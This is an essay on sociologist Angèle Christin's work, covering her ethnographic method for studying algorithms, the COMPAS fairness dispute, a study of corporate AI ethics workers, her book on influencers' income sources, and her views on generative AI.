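In *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, published in *Theory and Society*, Christin turned her experience into a method. Researchers often call algorithms "black boxes", meaning that one can see what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between. She gives four reasons for this, the first three from the information scholar Jenna Burrell. Companies keep their code secret. Most people can't read code anyway. Machine-learning systems change in ways that even programmers may not understand, and some systems are simply too big for anyone to trace a particular decision through them. (Google's internet services ran on more than two billion lines of code.)

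She responds by shifting attention from the code to the people and institutions around it. She borrows the idea of "enrolment" from Michel Callon, a sociologist who worked closely with Latour. In Callon's famous case, marine biologists in the 1970s tried to cultivate scallops in a bay in Brittany, which worked only as long as the fishermen stayed away and the larvae attached themselves to the collectors. When larvae stopped growing there and the fishermen went back to fishing, the project collapsed. Knowing everything about the design of the collectors would not have been enough to predict this. Christin thinks the effects of algorithms likewise depend on whether other people go along with them, and that an observer can watch this happen without access to the code.

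She proposes three strategies. "Refraction", named after the bending of light, means studying how a tool and a workplace change each other. Her main example is her research in newsrooms. "Comparison" means studying tools from different settings side by side to see what is peculiar to each, as she and Brayne did with the police and the courts. "Triangulation" means using algorithms in the fieldwork itself. In a study of YouTube creators, she and Rebecca Lewis contacted relevant people whom the platforms' recommendation systems suggested, which helped them find interviewees beyond their first contacts.

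Christin acknowledges that technology companies rarely let ethnographers in, so it is easier to study a tool's users than its makers. She adds that people still design, maintain and repair even those systems that interact mainly with each other, such as high-frequency trading programs.

Christin's claim that comparison can reveal a system's "inner workings" however secret its code seems too strong to me. Comparing police and court software shows what each is for and how staff understand it, but not how much weight a court tool gives to a defendant's age or whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. Finding that out requires an audit, which tests a system's results statistically. In the best-known example, described in her article, the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 10,000 defendants' files from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that a tool called COMPAS discriminated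 against African Americans. Other researchers then used the same data to argue for different measures of fairness.

An invented example shows what they were arguing about, and why nobody in a courtroom would notice it. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants. The tool labels 50 people in the first group "high risk", and 30 of them reoffend. In the second group it labels 20 people "high risk", and 12 reoffend. In both groups 60 per cent of the people with this label reoffend, so it is equally reliable. Suppose one in five of the people labelled "low risk" in each group also reoffends. That leaves 60 people in the first group who don't reoffend, and 20 of them, or 33 per cent, were labelled "high risk". In the second group it is 8 out of 72, or 11 per cent. People who don't reoffend are therefore three times as likely to be labelled "high risk" if they are in the first group.

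## Stanford: AI ethics inside companies, influencers and public views, to 2026

Christin published most of her research on courts while at Stanford, where she joined the communication department as an assistant professor, probably in 2016. From February to June 2020 she was a fellow of the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. She went there to work on influencers, but the pandemic soon arrived and she held her seminars online. She was then a visiting researcher with the Social Media Collective, a group at Microsoft Research New England. When she described these visits to Park in 2021, she was back at Stanford and still an assistant professor.

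She probably got tenure in 2022 or 2023. An undated Stanford STS profile calls her an associate professor and mentions four years of interviews with influencers, which she began in 2019. Her students celebrated her tenure with a neon sign that says "Professor Christin", like the ones in lifestyle influencers' feeds. By then she also had her courtesy appointment in sociology, where she had been only "affiliated faculty" in 2020.

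A courtesy appointment gives a professor a secondary title in another department, usually without extra pay or a vote in its affairs. By December 2025, Christin also held a senior fellowship at HAI alongside her main job. HAI gives research grants, publishes policy briefs and teaches policymakers about AI. She is also faculty director of the Digital Civil Society Lab, according to Stanford's *The diverse and precarious world of the "influencer economy"*, an account of a talk she gave before her latest book came out.

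Her course "The Politics of Algorithms" is one of the most popular in Stanford's programme in science, technology and society. Students read an essay in which Langdon Winner claimed that a New York planner built low overpasses to keep buses, and so poorer and black residents, away from Long Island's beaches. Historians have disputed the story, but it illustrates how a design could exclude people without anyone turning them away. Students also read Foucault on surveillance and Erving Goffman on how people present themselves, then discuss recent cases of algorithmic discrimination, quarrels on social media and "technosolutionism", the belief that every problem has a technical fix. Stanford last listed the course for 2024–25, when Christin also taught a class on tourism and social media in Kyoto.

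### Ethics workers without authority

Christin had studied people in newsrooms and courts who used software made by others. While she was researching influencers, she also joined a study of the companies that make software. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is about employees whose job was to get ethical concerns into AI products. Sanna Ali of Stanford led the study and did all the interviews. The other two authors were Riitta Katila, also of Stanford, and Andrew Smart of Google Research.

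Christin had written in 2020 that technology companies rarely let ethnographers in, and the team faced the same problem in this study. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or company lawyers advised against it, and four of those who agreed would not let Ali record them. Most of the 25 worked, or had worked, on "responsible AI" at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The team also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

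The main idea, as in her research on courts, is decoupling, the gap between policy and practice. Ali and colleagues distinguish policies that staff ignore from policies that staff carry out but that change little. They expected to find more of the second kind in AI ethics, because fairness is hard to measure. For example, a company might publish a fairness toolkit and pay a team to promote it, yet launch much the same products as before.

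They call the employees who try to close this gap "ethics entrepreneurs". The term adapts an idea from a 1988 essay by Paul DiMaggio, who taught Christin at Princeton. He described how people with enough resources build new institutions when they see a chance to advance interests they value. The ethics workers had such an interest but few resources. They could seldom order a change to a product, so they looked for allies and tried to persuade them.

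Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff. One interviewee, Kate (a pseudonym, like all the names in the study), said everyone told her they were happy to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and their bosses expected them to launch on schedule. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection meant delay. Several interviewees said reviews at the design stage had gone much better.

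Kate's solution was to avoid the vocabulary of AI ethics. "I very rarely say 'fairness' or 'ethics'", she told Ali. Instead, she offered to help teams make a better product, which was hard to object to. This probably works well when unfairness also makes a model perform badly, as with a speech recogniser that fails for some accents. It helps less when the harmful version sells better, or when the right answer is not to use AI at all, a situation several interviewees said had come up.

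Performance metrics made ethics work harder. Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff felt pressure to produce comparable numbers. James, a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement, said his team had to prove that the platform was causing real-world harm and that ignoring the harm would cost more than slowing the product down. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong. When ethics workers recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score they needed, such as 80 or 85 per cent, but often no law or agreed standard specified one.

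Constant reorganisation also undid their work. James had three bosses in three months. A new manager may be a nuisance for an engineer, but ethics workers relied on personal relationships instead of formal authority, so they lost some of their influence with each reshuffle.

Without a required review, the risk also fell on individuals, because someone had to choose to object to a launch and was then associated with the delay. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem surfaced, and "there were really no protections in place for me". Ayesha, a black woman, said the people most committed to the work were often those who had faced discrimination themselves. They felt they had to speak up and met more hostility when they did. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a black computer scientist whose departure from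 Google in 2020 made headlines.

The study gives good evidence of how the job felt but less of how often it succeeded, and it doesn't count how many objections changed a product. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but the most frightened probably refused, so it's hard to say which way the sample is biased. In a small check, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company, which suggests that the teams were isolated.

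A few interviewees worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of a project, with a committee to review sensitive uses, and they mostly liked this process. Interviewees also widely agreed that regulation would make executives take AI ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines, although some feared crude rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users. Ali and colleagues recommend more institutional support and protection for whistleblowers, and warn against relying on brave individuals.

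These interviews describe the industry as it was in about 2022, before chatbots became its most visible product. The teams may have gained authority or disappeared since then.

Christin and five co-authors also examined conflicting aims inside Meta. "Internal Fractures", their 2024 article summarised by Stanford HAI, analysed the company's public materials and found that it justified its decisions by appealing to user engagement, public debate and users' wellbeing. Different departments are responsible for each, which leads to conflict, and engagement usually takes priority. Public materials are a limited guide to private arguments, but the result fits what James described from inside a similar business.

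### Six years among influencers

Engagement matters just as much to influencers on these platforms, whom Christin began studying in 2019. She did more than a hundred interviews with influencers and the assistants, marketers and agents who work with them. She also worked as an unpaid virtual intern for an agent who negotiated influencers' deals. In *The future of influencers*, a Stanford Engineering podcast from May 2026, she said the other interns were about 18 and much better at the job than she was.

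She also tried posting. After a couple of weeks she was struggling to keep to a schedule, and she disliked the criticism and harassment from anonymous viewers. The brief experiment gave her some experience of a job she otherwise knew mainly from what people told her.

During the pandemic lockdowns, brands moved their advertising online, which Christin compared to a gold rush for influencers. She could not sit beside influencers as she had sat beside journalists. She told Stanford Engineering that she would have liked to, because many of the hard choices happen off camera. She instead studied how creators earn money and how platforms shape their relations with their audiences. The emphasis on money in her later book is therefore partly a result of what she could observe from home.

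This research led to a 2023 article, "The influencer pay gap: Platform labor meets racial capitalism". "Platform labor" is work whose pay and visibility depend on a digital platform, and "racial capitalism" is the idea that businesses profit from racial inequality. Christin had analysed influencers' rates of pay. According to Stanford's account of her talk, white men generally earned more from brand partnerships than women and people of colour did.

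Part of the difference in average pay may come from what advertisers consider "brand safe", which did not include, for example, posts supporting Black Lives Matter. But the difference could also reflect audience size, subject or skill at negotiating. Measuring discrimination would require comparing creators who are alike in those respects, and even that could miss some of it, since bias may affect who gets a large audience.

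### How income shapes content

This project led to Christin's book *Gurus, Hucksters, Entertainers* (University of Chicago Press, 2026), earlier titled *Follow Me*. The book covers vegan YouTubers, fathers on Instagram and "drama" channels, which comment on other creators' quarrels. Most of the people she interviewed had started out to share what they knew, or to help others as someone had once helped them, rather than to make money. When money did come, many saw an escape from a dull job and tried to go full-time. According to Christin, full-timers then tend to become one of the three types in the title, depending on who pays them.

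Christin calls influencers who live on brand deals hucksters. A huckster who posts videos about healthy eating might recommend a blender one week and a brand of oats the next. Each company pays her a fee plus a percentage of the sales she generates, and she usually needs many such companies. She avoids anything that might worry a sponsor, and her videos become repetitive. She also has to seem sincere about every product, which gets harder as the list grows.

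An influencer who depends on payments from the platform is an entertainer. YouTube and its rivals pay creators with enough followers and viewing time a share of the advertising revenue from their videos, usually 55 per cent. Nobody can reliably make a video go viral, so she posts constantly in the hope that one will. She soon sees from her statistics that people watch longer when she is shocking. In *Going Viral* (2026), an episode of the communication podcast Think Fast, Talk Smart, Christin gave the example of a nutrition influencer who starts to recommend very extreme diets. A public fight with another creator also works well, because it brings in that creator's audience.

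If her fans instead pay her directly, through subscriptions, donations, merchandise or expensive retreats, Christin calls her a guru. She no longer has to please a blender company, but she has to keep her followers loyal, usually by telling them that she speaks the truth while others try to silence her. Fans may also demand purity. Christin's example is a vegan YouTuber known as Freelee the Banana Girl, who promoted an all-fruit diet.

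The three types often attack each other, and gurus in particular accuse creators with sponsors of being fake. These quarrels attract viewers, so the platforms profit from them while the creators put up with the harassment. Most creators think of themselves as entrepreneurs, but Christin argues that they work for the platforms, which own the means of reaching an audience and can change the rules at any time.

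The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it's harder to show that the source of income shaped the content rather than the reverse. Someone with extreme views may lose sponsors and turn to fans because nobody else will pay. A good test would compare creators' posts before and after they switched from one source to another. Christin told Stanford Engineering that her picture of the guru's world was "a bit of a caricature", and she advises beginners to combine several sources of income, which works better in her experience. If creators do combine them, the three types are better understood as financial pressures, and many working creators probably face all three.

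Christin says she rarely takes normative positions, but after 15 years of studying social media she has concluded that it should not depend entirely on advertising. Newspapers, she points out, earned roughly half their money from readers and half from advertisers, so if one source shrank they still had the other. She wants users to pay with money instead of giving up their data, for example by subscribing to creators they like. But in her own account, direct payment from fans is what turns people into gurus. A subscription to a whole platform might avoid this, since no single creator would have to keep the subscribers loyal. A mixture of income might also help, as it did for newspapers, but the book's evidence gives little reason to think that paying creators directly would make them calmer.

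The book has drawn little independent reaction so far. Liz Else reviewed it briefly and favourably in *New Scientist*, repeating its call to rethink the economics of social media. The publisher reprints part of that review, along with praise from three scholars, including danah boyd, who had worked with Christin at Data & Society. Christin is due to discuss the book with the historian Hannah Zeavin on 9 December 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Angèle Christin & Hannah Zeavin*.

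### Public views on AI

In her current project, Christin returns to comparing France and the United States. She is again a fellow of the Paris Institute for Advanced Study from October to December 2026, studying how astrophysicists use generative AI. She has been observing researchers at Stanford's Kavli Institute for Particle Physics and Astrophysics and at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory, and plans to add a French laboratory.

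According to the project description, most scientists now use generative AI daily, especially for coding, but the money and publicity around the technology have often drowned out criticism of working conditions at data-labelling companies and of the environmental cost of data centres. One of the project's questions is what scientists lose when they turn to an AI instead of a human colleague. This matters most for students, who learn much of their trade by working with more experienced people.

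Astrophysics is a convenient field to study because it has large public datasets, shared software and a literature index of more than 15 million items. These all help AI tools work well, so the findings may not carry over to fields such as medicine, where much of the data is private.

On the *Think Fast, Talk Smart* podcast in March 2026, Christin said she was also starting a project on the emotions around generative AI, including hope, fear, hate and disappointment.

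She was more forthcoming in December 2025, when HAI asked its faculty for predictions. In *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025), she made fun of San Francisco's billboards for their "slightly manic tone" and expected more realism about AI. She called it a fantastic tool for some tasks and a problem for others, such as writing final essays for students who haven't done the reading. She expected its effect to be moderate in many cases, with "some efficiency and creativity gain here, some extra labor and tedium there". She also thought the AI investment bubble might stop growing without necessarily bursting.

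Her forecast about AI's effects is hard to score, because AI could have a moderate effect in many workplaces and still have an enormous one in a few. The forecast was about work and investment, and she did not discuss catastrophic risk or regulation in it. She wanted more detailed research on what AI can and can't do.

She has also written an HAI brief with Evani Radiya-Dixit on the term "Global South" in AI ethics and policy. They find the term too limited and want work in this area to address specific regions and their power structures.

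Her oldest complaint is about research on digital technology. In 2021 she told Park that a "generalized amnesia" affected most of it, as scholars raced to cover each new platform, cryptocurrency or form of AI. She said many of the changes they were discovering had been under way for more than two centuries, and that they would find much that was familiar in Marx, Weber or Simmel. Many philosophers and economists were then moving into AI ethics. She didn't mind that, but wished more cultural sociologists would join them.

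When people ask whether the pressure for clicks is new, Christin points to the memoirs of nineteenth-century editors, who already wrote that they had to give the audience what it wanted and used celebrity stories to pay for serious ones. Those editors sold the newspaper as a whole and had only a rough idea of what people read. Online, readers could choose individual articles, and newsrooms could see how far they scrolled.
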